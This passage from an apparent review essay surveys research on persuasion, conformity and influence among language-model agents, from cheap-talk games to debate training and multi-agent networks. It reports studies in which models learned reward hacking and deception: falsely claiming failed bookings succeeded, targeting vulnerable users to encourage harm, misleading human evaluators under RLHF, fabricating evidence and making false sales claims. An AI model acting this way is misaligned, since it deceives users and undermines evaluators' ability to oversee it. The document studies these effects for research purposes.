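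When the two sides' interests were the same, babbling did not last. Suppose the lathe seller happens to use one message slightly more often for good lathes. The buyer raises its estimate a little on seeing that message. The message then becomes more rewarding to send for good lathes and less rewarding for bad ones, so the seller uses it still more selectively. In 1,000 simulated runs that started from babbling, with 21 possible conditions, the agents always obtained at least 98% of the benefit available from full honesty, but never all of it, partly because the speaker's random experiments had made the listener cautious.

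Calvano and colleagues proved that when the speaker's bias is above a small threshold, its habits do not converge to any equilibrium. In their simulations, with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, sellers of the best lathes all send the same message. Below them, a seller at each level learns to copy the message used for slightly better lathes. Sellers of those lathes then switch to the message used for lathes better than theirs, and so on upwards. The message abandoned at the bottom has no particular meaning until sellers in the middle adopt it, and the cycle continues. Even so, the messages in use at any moment reveal more than those in the best equilibrium, and both sides do better.

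This matters for the view that interaction creates abilities, because the speaker and listener adapt to each other throughout the simulation, yet the speaker never gets better at raising the listener's estimates. It keeps finding new exaggerations, but a listener that knows its habits still makes estimates that average out to the truth. Like the rock-paper-scissors players discussed earlier, the speaker keeps adapting without improving. An arms race could make speakers more persuasive only if they had something to get better at, such as finding evidence that a listener can check.

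The listener's perfect knowledge is a strong assumption, but Calvano and colleagues found similar results when the listener only learned faster than the speaker. They conjecture that a listener that lagged behind the speaker would receive less information, and that communication might even collapse into babbling. Such a listener could also be misled on average until it caught up.

### Language models as speakers and listeners

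Language-model agents have partly shared interests in much of the work people give them. Two agents arranging a meeting both fail if they never agree on a time, even if they prefer different times. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026) notes that in games with several players, cheap talk can help some of them form a coalition. The evidence available to an agent depends on its tools. A buying agent can check a rival's claims about delivery records if it can open those records, but not if it sees only the conversation.

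Commitment is weaker between language model agents. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) treats advice from language models as cheap talk rather than Bayesian persuasion, because the models speak after seeing the facts and cannot bind themselves to a policy that others can verify. An operator could publish an agent's instructions, but the other side would also need proof that the agent was following them. Promises are not much of a substitute, since *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that leading models easily break public promises out of self-interest. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) used the Bayesian framework to train persuaders, but the speaker saw the truth before writing its message, and only the listener's weights stayed fixed.

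Reputation requires listeners to recognise a speaker and remember how it behaved. Listeners can save notes to help them remember, but an operator can rename an agent with a bad record. A company that sends the same agent to the same exchange every day has more to lose from a lie than someone who can open a new account.

Post-training for honesty might make language models reluctant to exploit a listener, and Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested this with the Crawford–Sobel game. They gave eight models the true number, the bias and the payoffs, and asked for a message to the listener. The models added the bias to the true number and reported the sum, rather than telling the truth or being vague. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of their reports were within 0.002 of that sum, although a third of the prompts stressed that accuracy and honesty were important.

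Such a report exaggerates, but anyone who knows the bias can subtract it and recover the truth. The messages therefore contained far more information than any equilibrium allows, about 4.5 times as much at a bias of 0.12. People who play the game in laboratories also reveal more than the theory predicts, but the models came closer to full disclosure.

When Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the models how many intervals the equilibrium has, the four reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, while the other four almost never did. The reasoning models may have recalled the formula from their training data instead of deriving it, but they could produce the strategic answer and did not do so unprompted. Doing so would not have helped them, because the listener was a statistical calculation fitted to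 each model's messages. It corrected for exaggeration automatically, and vagueness would only have made its estimates worse. The experiment therefore doesn't show what the models would do where vagueness would help them.

It also leaves out buyers that take the seller's numbers literally, and the models' strategy works best against them. Adding the bias to the truth gives the seller exactly the estimate it wants from such a buyer. Language models may be this literal, since *Cooperate to Compete* describes them as far from rational and prone to human biases. A buying agent that had dealt with the lathe seller many times could learn to subtract 0.05 from every report, while a newcomer that believed the reports would overestimate every lathe by that amount.

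## Whether rewards for other goals teach agents to persuade

A seller's agent that learns from its results can profit from buyers who are this literal. If the developer keeps training the lathe seller and rewards it for higher sale prices, the training will favour messages that make buyers overvalue a lathe.

Whether persuasion that language models learn from rewards counts as designed depends on what the rewards are for. Researchers have rewarded models for changing a listener's opinion, but also for winning a game, selling a product or getting a thumbs-up from a user. The less directly the reward depends on changing someone's mind, the stronger the case that nobody designed the persuasion. The number of agents that have to learn also matters. If a single model improves by practising on an audience that never changes, trial and error explains its skill without an arms race between agents.

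### Rewarding a change of mind

Cheng and You rewarded persuasion directly. They trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B (the speaker), to argue for claims on controversial subjects to a larger one, Llama-3.1-8B (the listener). The listener gave its position on a seven-point scale from strong opposition to strong support, and the speaker's reward grew as the listener moved towards the claim. After training the speaker on about 2,700 examples, they also tested it with two listeners from other developers. The table shows how many points each listener moved on average over three rounds of messages.

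| Listener | Before the speaker's training | After the speaker's training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, used in training | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Mistral 7B, new | 1.34 | 1.67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, new | 0.80 | 0.86 |

The skill carried over to both new listeners, though only slightly to Qwen, so it did not depend entirely on weaknesses peculiar to one model. But the training did not make the speaker a strong persuader. Llama-3.1-8B without this training moved the same Llama listener by 0.42 points, and the much larger DeepSeek-R1 moved it by 1.27. Cheng and You recruited 45 people to judge whether the listener's changes of mind were reasonable, but nobody tested whether the trained speaker could persuade a person.

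*Learning to Persuade Exposes How Easily LLMs Abandon Correct Beliefs* (2026) reports a much larger effect, with success rising from about 24% to over 93%. The skill again carried over to other models. In both cases the researchers rewarded persuasion itself, so the results show that trial and error can teach it, but they don't show that it arises when nobody is trying to produce it.

### Finding the imposter

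Some games reward persuasion only when it leads listeners to the truth. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Liu and Xia (2025) had small language models play a version of Among Us, in which one player is secretly an imposter and the others are crewmates. The players move around a grid of rooms, where the crewmates try to finish tasks and the imposter tries to kill them. When a crewmate reports a body, the survivors hold a discussion, speaking twice each, and then vote on whom to eject. The crewmates win if they eject the imposter or finish their tasks, and the imposter wins if only one crewmate is left.

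A crewmate can learn little from winning or losing about what it should have said. It may argue well and lose the vote, or vote for the wrong player and win anyway because the others voted correctly. Sarkar and colleagues therefore added separate training signals for listening and speaking.

To train listening, the software prompts every living crewmate to say whom it would vote for, once before the discussion and again between messages. Training uses the imposter's true identity to raise the probability that a crewmate gives to that player. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of this probability, which is about 2.3 when a crewmate gives the imposter a 10% chance and about 0.1 when it gives a 90% chance. A crewmate can reduce its penalty only by drawing better conclusions from what it has seen and heard.

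The software rewards speaking by adding up the probabilities that all the living crewmates give to the true imposter, before and after each message. The speaker's reward is proportional to the change in this total. Suppose three crewmates are alive, Green is the imposter, and the crewmates give Green probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, a total of 0.9. One of them says it saw Green walking away from the body, and the probabilities change to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6, a total of 1.4. The speaker earns 0.5 times a constant. If it had accused an innocent player and the total had fallen to 0.6, it would have lost 0.3 times the same constant.

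This rewards influence directly, because the speaker is rewarded for changing what the group believes. Unlike the influence reward that Natasha Jaques and colleagues used in 2019, it also specifies which way those beliefs should change. The researchers therefore designed the persuasion, although they did not choose the crewmates' arguments.

The crewmates trained without the speaking reward are more relevant to whether persuasion can arise without being designed. They had only the game's own rewards and the listening signal, yet they often shared their suspicions in the discussions. Adding the speaking reward raised their win rate only a little, to twice that of crewmates trained on the game's rewards alone, so most of the gain came with the listening signal.

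Sarkar and colleagues conclude that learning to listen improves speaking indirectly. The win rate cannot establish this, because a group will also win more often if its members say the same things as before but understand them better. Testing whether the crewmates had become better speakers would require showing their earlier and later messages to a listener that had not changed. The tests included one crewmate with fixed weights, but the other crewmates had trained alongside it, and no people played.

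The crewmates also found a way to win without persuading anybody. When all of them were trained together, they sometimes learned to stay silent, so that only the imposter spoke and the others could vote it out. This won nearly every game at first, so the crewmates had no reason to argue. Sarkar and colleagues prevented it by keeping one crewmate's weights fixed, so that the whole group could not adopt the strategy. They also had to keep the models close to ordinary English, because otherwise the messages turned into random fragments. Without these choices, training might have produced no discussion.

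Although the crewmates were rewarded for leading others to the truth, they sometimes made up evidence against the real imposter. This worked because the reward depended on whom the listeners suspected, not on whether the message was accurate. By the usual distinction this is deception, even though it led the listeners to the right answer.

The imposters got the opposite speaking reward, and they learned to imitate the crewmates' way of talking and accuse someone else. Imposters using the untrained model also did this to some extent when they faced strong crewmates. The training therefore strengthened something the model could already do, which it may have done by copying the players who spoke before it.

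Over several rounds of self-play, crewmates and imposters trained against earlier versions of each other. The crewmates' win rate soon settled between 51% and 56%. As in the self-play experiments with simpler games, a steady win rate does not show whether either side was still improving.

### Competing for customers, voters and readers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when a language model learns from sales instead of from changes of opinion. The model wrote two pitches for the same product, with some private reasoning before each. Twenty simulated customers, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini but with different biographies, read both pitches and each chose one. El and Zou then trained the model to be more likely to produce the pitch most customers chose, along with the reasoning behind it. In another version, the model also learned to predict what the customers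 had thought about the two pitches.

El and Zou did the same with campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. They tested two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 1,024 products, candidates and articles that were not used in training. They then used GPT-4o to check the messages for false or misleading claims.

Rewarding a model when a customer chooses its pitch over another is close to rewarding persuasion directly. The models were also asked to write pitches and campaign statements, so it is not surprising that they tried to persuade. But the training did not reward false claims as such, and the models were instructed to be truthful. The table gives the results for the training version in which the models also learned to predict the audience's thoughts. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement.

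| Task | Model | Win rate against its untrained version | False or misleading messages before | False or misleading messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

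The models became more successful in every case, though Qwen barely improved at selling. False claims became more common in five of the six cases, but some of these increases are tiny. In sales, Llama made false claims in only about three more pitches out of 1,024, and in two of the three runs of the check the share was the same before and after training. The evidence is much stronger for Qwen's social media posts, where the share with false claims almost tripled and hardly varied between runs.

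The paper's abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of the training. In the version where sales rose 6.3%, deceptive marketing rose 5.7%.

The rise in false claims also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people only by traits such as age, education and income, the models again learned to win more often, and misleading sales pitches again became more common. But false claims in the election messages did not increase on average. El and Zou suggest that some false claims may work only on an audience with the worldviews and experiences that a biography describes.

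Whether customers can check a claim could also affect how often trained models make false ones. One trained model's sales pitch described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. A simulated customer who sees only the two pitches cannot discover this, but a real person could look up the material or return the case. El and Zou accept that training on real people's feedback might therefore produce fewer false claims.

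Training Llama to sell to language models also made it more convincing to people. In 925 comparisons, human participants preferred the trained model's pitch 56.2% of the time, almost the same as the 55.9% among simulated customers. The participants only said which description would make them more likely to buy; they did not spend money.

It is less clear that the training gave Llama a new ability. El and Zou selected the better of two pitches the model had already written and made similar ones more likely. They compared the trained model with the untrained one, and a better prompt might have achieved the same improvement.

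In El and Zou's study, the competing pitches came from one model and the customers never learned to resist them, so one learner with an audience was enough to produce the result, although the paper presents itself as a study of competition. The setup may still resemble markets in which agents do the shopping. As El and Zou point out, a seller's agent in such a market would have to convince a language model, so practice on simulated customers would prepare it for the real task.

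### Learning from approval

In 2024, a year before El and Zou's experiments, two other groups of researchers rewarded models for replies that users or evaluators approved of. This reward is even further from persuasion than El and Zou's, and it is similar to what developers use to train ordinary assistants.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked the model to book something, but the booking tool failed. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the failure. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, and sometimes to make users doubt whether they wanted it.

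In another setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The simulation gave a good experience to users who went ahead, and this could lead them to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and users became much more likely to go ahead.

The second setting is a clear case of indirect reward. Nobody rewarded the model for changing the user's decision, but the decision affected a later rating, and training reinforced the advice that led to that decision. However, Williams and colleagues did a great deal to produce this result. They decided that the harmful choice would turn out to be pleasant, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

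They argue that the problem could arise even if very few real users behaved like this. In conversations that resembled therapy, they set only 2% of users to reward the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to identify these users from their background information and encourage them, while giving the others appropriate advice. It still learned to target them when the background information no longer implied that they were gullible. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found little or nothing wrong with the trained models.

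Williams and colleagues tried to remove the behaviour by having another language model exclude conversations with harmful replies from the training data. The booking assistant then stopped lying about successful bookings, but it learned to steer users away from making a booking instead. The filtering had left in place the incentive to avoid bad ratings, and this subtler form of influence avoided them equally well.

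Only simulated users took part, so these results do not show that the model could influence a real person. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with real people in a less dramatic setting. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually begins by training a separate model to predict people's ratings. Those predictions then replace human ratings as the language model's reward.

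Wen and colleagues used this method on a model that answered questions about long passages by choosing one of two answers and arguing for it. In one version, the predictor had learned from people's general preferences between chatbot replies, and in another from their judgments of arguments about such passages. A second model wrote computer programs and got a reward if a program passed the two simplest available tests, which stood in for the quick checks people tend to make.

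After the training, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgments and were not told which outputs came from a trained model. The models' accuracy had barely changed, but the judges approved of their outputs more often and accepted many more wrong ones.

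| What the training rewarded | Increase in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that fit people's general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Answers with arguments that people find convincing | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs that pass two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

When the models were rewarded for convincing arguments, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the answers, which is worse than chance. They put at least as much effort into evaluating the trained models as the untrained ones, so carelessness does not explain the difference.

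A further test suggests that the reward was the cause. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often. Under the imperfect reward, the models had learned to produce output that scored well, and people had enough of the same weaknesses as the reward for it to work on them too. As in El and Zou's sales experiment, the skill carried over to people who had not taken part in the training.

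The programs have little to do with persuasion, because they passed the evaluators' tests without arguing for anything. The answers are more relevant, because both the trained and the untrained models made up evidence, but the trained ones made it more believable and contradicted themselves less. Most of this was deception, though the models also chose real quotations selectively. The researchers had wanted correct answers, and the general predictor came from an ordinary source of human feedback. This is among the best evidence from the language-model experiments discussed here that a reward for another goal can make a model more convincing to people. It required only one learner and a fixed reward, not a population of agents.

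### Whether a rival changes what a speaker learns

Competing against another speaker might still teach a model something that practicing on an audience does not. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) compared the two in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They cite Wen and colleagues as evidence that a model can learn to mislead when it only has to satisfy an evaluator, and they wanted to know whether an opponent would prevent this.

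Their debates were about short stories. The debaters could read the whole story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted. One debater defended the correct answer to a question, and the other defended a tempting wrong one. Each gave a first speech without seeing the opponent's, then a second after reading it. The judge was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo that the researchers had trained on human judgments of earlier debates.

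In the version without a rival, a single speaker, called a consultant, argued to the judge for one answer. That answer was correct half the time.

In both versions, the reward was the judge's confidence in the speaker's answer, so it rewarded persuasion directly. Arnesen and colleagues trained the model by having it debate a copy of itself. At each turn, they generated two possible speeches, continued the debate from both, and made the model more likely to produce the speech that led to the more favourable judgment.

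Both kinds of speaker became more convincing. The fully trained debater beat the version from before this training in 82.5% of debates. The consultant's success rate rose from 36% to about 50%, so it learned to persuade this judge without a rival.

Training did affect how the speakers persuaded. By the end, debaters quoted about twice as much of the story as they had at the start. Consultants quoted 70% less, although the results varied so much that this drop is barely distinguishable from chance, and nearly everything they quoted in their second speeches repeated their first. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points as the debaters improved, but did not change as the consultants improved.

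The debaters' skill also carried over better to a new judge. Arnesen and colleagues had a different model, GPT-4o, judge speakers from various stages of training. If a speaker has learned something generally convincing, the versions that do well with the original judge should also do well with the new one. The correlation between win rates with the two judges was 0.98 for debaters, close to a perfect 1, but only 0.51 for consultants. Arnesen and colleagues suspect that the consultants had learned what convinced the original judge in particular.

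This is the best evidence from these experiments that competition creates a more general ability to persuade. But before self-play, the debaters had trained on transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4, so part of their skill came from examples. The second judge was also closely related to the first, and neither was human.

The debaters also seemed to gain little from answering each other. Arnesen and colleagues showed the judge speeches by two consultants who defended opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments. The judge was right 75% of the time, compared with 77% for debates and 68% with only one consultant. Debates with a single round of speeches, where no reply was possible, helped the judge as much as debates with two.

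Most of the benefit to the judge therefore came from comparing evidence for both answers. The rival may have mattered in training for a similar reason, since an unsupported claim looks weaker beside a speech that quotes the story. A speaker would then have a reason to find better evidence even without an escalating series of arguments and replies. The judge also never learned from one debate to the next, so the experiment does not show what speakers would learn if their listeners adapted to them.

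## Whether influence between language models is persuasion or conformity

A judge that sides with a debater may have found the quoted passages convincing, but a language model often changes its answer simply because another agent gave a different one. If most of the influence in a group of agents works this way, their agreement is poor evidence that any of them can persuade. Researchers can separate persuasion from conformity by varying what a listener sees, from only a list of other agents' choices to a choice with a full argument for it.

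### Agreement without arguments

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, tested agents that saw each other's opinions but no arguments for them. *Science Advances* published a later version in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*. Each agent in a group held one of two meaningless opinions, k or z, and half the group started with each. Software picked one agent at a time and showed it a list of all the others, described as its friends, giving each one's random name and the letter it supported. The agent then had to say which opinion it wanted to support.

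The agents had no memory, so they couldn't see their own previous choice. They got no reward for agreeing, unlike the agents in the naming game, who earned points for matching. The software also swapped the two letters at random, so that a model's slight bias toward one of them would not push the group toward it.

In groups of 50, agents running on Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo still reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while those running on GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never did. De Marzo told Dolan that the experiment measured "conformity in its purest form" (*Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, 2026).

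One formula described nine of the ten models well. Let *m* be an opinion's lead, meaning the share of agents that support it minus the share that support the other. The probability that an agent chooses this opinion is

*P* = ½ [1 + tanh(*βm*)]

Here tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 and passes through 0 when the lead is 0. De Marzo and colleagues call the number *β* the majority force. If *β* is 0, the agent in effect tosses a coin. The larger it is, the more reliably the agent follows even a small majority. The exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which sometimes went against small majorities. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the rest.

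Suppose *β* is 1.5 and the group is split 60–40. The lead is 0.2, so *βm* is 0.3, its hyperbolic tangent is about 0.29, and the next agent has a 65% chance of choosing the majority opinion. Since 65% is more than 60%, the majority tends to grow. At 80–20 the chance is 86%, so the majority still tends to grow, until it levels off at about 93–7, where the next agent has a 93% chance of joining it. If *β* is only 0.8, a 60–40 split gives the next agent a 58% chance of joining the majority, which then tends to shrink back towards half. A stable majority forms only when *β* is above 1.

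A group at 93% is not yet unanimous. In a group of 20, the remaining 7% is one or two agents, and chance will soon bring them over. In a group of 1,000 it is about 70 agents, who will practically never all switch at once. De Marzo and colleagues calculate that full agreement is realistic only if *β* is above about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is roughly the strength at which a single dissenter would remain on average. That is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, the majority force also weakens as the group grows, so each model has a size beyond which agreement becomes very unlikely:

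| Model | Version | Approximate limit on group size |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 30 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | Above 1,000, the largest group tested |

When 150 agents running on Llama 3 70B failed to agree in one simulation, the researchers split them into two groups by opinion. They kept splitting the resulting groups in the same way until the groups were small enough to agree, as a group of 25 agents did.

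All ten models came out between mid-2023 and mid-2024, so they were at least two years old when the journal published the study. Among them, the models that did better on tests of general knowledge and reasoning could coordinate in larger groups, but that trend may not have continued. The comparison in the study's title with human groups, which usually stay below a few hundred people without formal institutions, is also loose. Öz (2026) points out in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that people coordinate through relationships, language and shared goals, while these agents only saw a series of simple choices.

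Researchers disagree about why the majority force weakens in larger groups. To check whether the models were losing count, De Marzo and colleagues gave them nearly balanced sequences of 501 letters and asked for the most frequent letter. GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 75%, although only GPT-4 Turbo follows majorities in large groups. De Marzo and colleagues conclude that the effect comes from the social wording of the prompt. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes it to perception, because models recognise a strong majority in a list of any length but get worse at detecting a weak one as the list grows. The counting test doesn't rule this out, since it left out the names that the agents also had to read.

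Under either explanation, a group of agents can become unanimous without any of them giving a reason. The agreement is a pattern in the group, like the clusters in Schelling's segregation model, and no agent has become more persuasive.

Conformity has limits when the options have meaningful names. When the researchers named the opinions "yes" and "no", the models preferred "yes" so strongly that even a unanimous group did not always win an agent over. But in two follow-up studies that Dolan describes, neither yet peer-reviewed, agents gave way to the group on questions where they had a clear view of their own. In one, models that compared the lengths of lines in pictures were always right when they answered alone, but began to give wrong answers when the prompt said that a group had chosen those answers. The effect was stronger when the group consisted of "scientists" or "judges" than when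 it consisted of "kids" or "chatbots".

In the other follow-up, researchers gave groups of 50 agents pairs of opposing positions on subjects such as environmental policy. The groups often got stuck for long periods on a position that their members would have rejected individually, because early exchanges had happened to produce a majority for it. A few agents programmed never to change position could also move a group to a different position, which the group kept after the researchers removed those agents. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* that interaction can magnify, create or overturn the biases of individual models, and that the effect does not grow in proportion to group size.

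### What one dissenting answer can do

Most agents in use see more than a list of votes, because another agent's answer usually comes with an explanation. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when the answer and the explanation conflict. The study used seven open models from Google, Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI, and three tasks with two possible answers each: deciding whether a text was positive or negative, whether a remark was sarcastic or literal, and whether the answer to a tricky factual question was yes or no.

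Two models answered separately and explained their answers. If they disagreed, the researchers showed one model, the listener, both answers and both explanations, and asked it to reconsider. The researchers repeated each step ten times. If a listener called a remark sarcastic in all ten first attempts, and literal in seven of ten attempts after seeing the other model's answer, its influence score for that remark was 0.7.

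Among the larger models, most pairings scored above 0.5, and many above 0.75. Being asked twice does not explain these scores, because almost no listener changed its answer when the other model agreed with it. The influence raised accuracy most for sarcasm, the hardest task, but generally lowered it for positive and negative texts, the easiest task, where listeners must have given up more right answers than wrong ones.

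To find out how much the explanations contributed, Laustsen and colleagues removed them in a further test with two models on the sarcasm task. In another version, they kept the explanations but hid the listener's own first answer.

| Listener | Speaker | Influence in the full exchange | Without any explanations | Without the listener's own first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Qwen 72B | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
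| Qwen 72B | Llama 70B | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.76 |

For Llama, a contrary answer from one other agent had about 85% as much effect without an explanation as with one, which looks much more like conformity than persuasion. But Qwen became four times as easy to influence when explanations were removed, likely because the test removed Qwen's own explanation as well as Llama's. A model that can reread its own reasons can compare them with the other agent's answer, so explanations can also help a model keep its belief. Removing only the speaker's explanation would show more clearly what that explanation adds.

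In the full exchange, Qwen sometimes became more committed to its first answer after reading Llama's objection, which Laustsen and colleagues call backfiring. On average, this happened in 15% of exchanges about sarcasm, 12% about factual questions and 7% about positive and negative texts. A listener that only copied others would not do this. Backfiring largely disappeared when Qwen saw only the bare answers, which suggests that something in the explanations caused it. Explanations from smaller models provoked more backfiring, perhaps because the listener treated a poor argument as evidence for its own answer.

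A last variation swapped the two models' contributions, so that the listener saw its own answer and explanation as the other agent's, and the other agent's as its own. The swap would have made no difference if only the supposed source of an answer mattered. But Llama 70B moved less towards its own contribution than it had towards the one from GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI (0.43 compared with 0.58), and GPT-OSS moved more towards its own than it had towards Llama's (0.39 compared with 0.11). Both models therefore gave more weight to what GPT-OSS had written, whichever model it was attributed to. Some of this could be a preference for the answers themselves, since answers and explanations were swapped together, but Llama had originally rejected the answers it now favoured. This is good evidence that the content of an explanation matters, at least for this pair of models on this task.

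### Length, repetition and fallacies

An explanation can also influence a model for reasons unrelated to the explanation's quality. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this with reasoning models in *Reasoning or Rambling?*. They told one model to argue for a particular answer and measured how often the listener adopted it. On factual questions, they used only cases in which the listener had started with the right answer, so whenever it adopted the other model's answer, it switched to a wrong one.

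The speaker's written thinking is normally hidden from the listener. When Zhao and colleagues attached it to the message, the rate of persuasion rose from 46.3% to 65.8%. They then replaced the thinking with padding, random text or a repeated conclusion, each as long as the original thinking.

| What came with the speaker's message | Listeners who adopted the speaker's answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
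| The speaker's own thinking | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding | 62.3% |
| Random text | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated | 70.9% |
| Another model's thinking about the same question | 32.4% |

Padding alone produced about four-fifths of the gain from real thinking, and repeating the conclusion worked better than reasoning. In a separate test that varied message length, longer messages were usually more persuasive too.

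Length also helped language models persuade people in the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, but there the extra words contained more claims that a listener could check. The random text contained none, and it probably would not have convinced a human audience.

The content had some effect on listeners. Attaching another model's thinking made the message less persuasive than attaching nothing, presumably because that thinking often pointed to a different answer. Listeners seem to have detected when the material contradicted the speaker, but were apparently much worse at detecting when it was empty. The rates are uncertain because the right answer was always option A and the speaker's was always option D. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the two, the rates changed, but the pattern across models stayed the same.

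Bad arguments, like empty ones, can change a language model's opinion. In *Selective agreement, not sycophancy*, Cau, Pansanella and colleagues (2025) had groups of agents debate over several rounds. The groups consistently moved towards agreement, but the agents did not adopt every opinion they met. They were more likely to accept an opinion if the framing of the discussion made it agreeable. They often argued fallaciously, and the fallacies measurably changed listeners' opinions, especially fallacies of relevance, where the reason has no bearing on the claim, and fallacies of credibility, which concern how far to trust a source.

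Cau and colleagues describe this as structured persuasion rather than blind conformity. The agents' selectiveness supports them, since an agent that only followed the majority would accept any opinion with enough supporters. But a preference for agreeable opinions could come from the model's post-training, in which case the groups would have drifted the same way regardless of who argued or how well. The effect of the fallacies is stronger evidence of persuasion, because an agent that changes its opinion in response to a bad argument has still been persuaded. It is weaker evidence of skill if the listener would have accepted almost anything that looked like a reason.

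### Susceptible listeners and skilled speakers

When one agent changes another's mind, the speaker may be persuasive or the listener may be susceptible. Laustsen and colleagues compared these influences by averaging each large model's influence scores on each task, once as a listener and once as a speaker. The listeners' averages varied nearly twice as much, with a standard deviation of 0.19 compared with 0.10 for the speakers. Whether an answer changed therefore depended more on the listener than the speaker.

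Google's Gemma 27B was the most easily influenced listener on every task. Its average score on sarcasm was 0.89, although it had given the same answer in all ten attempts for nearly every text. GPT-OSS 20B changed its answer far more often when it worked alone, but it was the hardest to influence, with an average of 0.28. Across models and tasks, the more consistent a model was by itself, the easier it was to influence. That correlation rests on only four models and three tasks, but it is enough to show that a model can answer consistently and still be easy to influence.

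Zhao and colleagues also found that the listener mattered more than the speaker. Models that did worse on a mathematics test were easier to persuade, but a speaker's mathematical ability made little difference to how often it persuaded others. Letting the listener think before answering a factual question made it harder to mislead, as did a prompt telling it to examine the logic and evidence of what it read. However, the prompt could also make the listener dismiss good arguments.

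These results seem to conflict with those of De Marzo and colleagues, where the more capable models were the ones that followed the majority. The difference probably comes from the questions. Neither k nor z is correct, so the other agents' choices are the only information a model has. A capable model can often answer a factual question correctly on its own, which gives it more reason to resist the other agents. Laustsen and colleagues found that larger models were no better at resisting than smaller ones of the same family, but size is only a rough guide to ability, and many of their sarcasm questions may have been too ambiguous for knowledge to help.

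None of this shows that skill in speaking is unimportant. The speakers in Laustsen and colleagues' experiment wrote their explanations before they knew that anyone disagreed, and nobody had asked them to persuade. They could not choose reasons to suit a listener, so by the definition used here they did not attempt persuasion. The experiment measures how easily models give way to an explanation that was not aimed at them.

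In Cheng and You's experiment, where the speakers did try to persuade, the choice of speaker mattered about as much as the choice of listener. The small Llama model they started with moved Mistral 7B about six times as far as it moved a larger Llama, and DeepSeek-R1 moved that larger Llama about six times as far as the small model did. So a much better speaker can make a large difference even to a listener that is hard to persuade. Some of DeepSeek-R1's advantage could have come from its longer messages, because the results don't separate the effect of length from that of quality.

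This complicates the idea that agents could learn to persuade by interacting. Suppose the agents that bid for bearings keep learning from their results, and their rivals respond to messages as Zhao and colleagues' listeners did. Repeating "withdraw your bid" twenty times would then be more profitable than finding out about late shipments, and it is an easier tactic to discover. Interaction would make the agents more successful by teaching them to exploit a weakness of language models rather than to argue. They would have a reason to look for better evidence only once their rivals had learned to ignore repetition.

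### How influence spreads through a network

In larger systems, an argument can also reach an agent through others who repeat it. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) reports 4,400 simulations of this on social networks of 18 to 42 agents, with connections copied from real groups of Twitter users. The agents could post, comment, repost, like and follow. In half of the simulations, the researchers told the agent with the most followers to argue for a policy statement. In the other half, a second agent argued against it.

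After each of ten rounds, the researchers asked every agent except the persuaders how far it agreed with the statement, and converted the probabilities of its possible answers into a score from 0 to 1. With one persuader, 69% to 83% of the agents in four of the five networks moved at least 0.1 towards its position, depending on the model and the network. In the fifth, where the agents had many more connections to one another, only 22% to 52% did. With two persuaders, the average opinion ended up close to what the model would have said without any discussion. If arguments on both sides roughly cancel out, the outcome depends on the preferences the model acquired in training.

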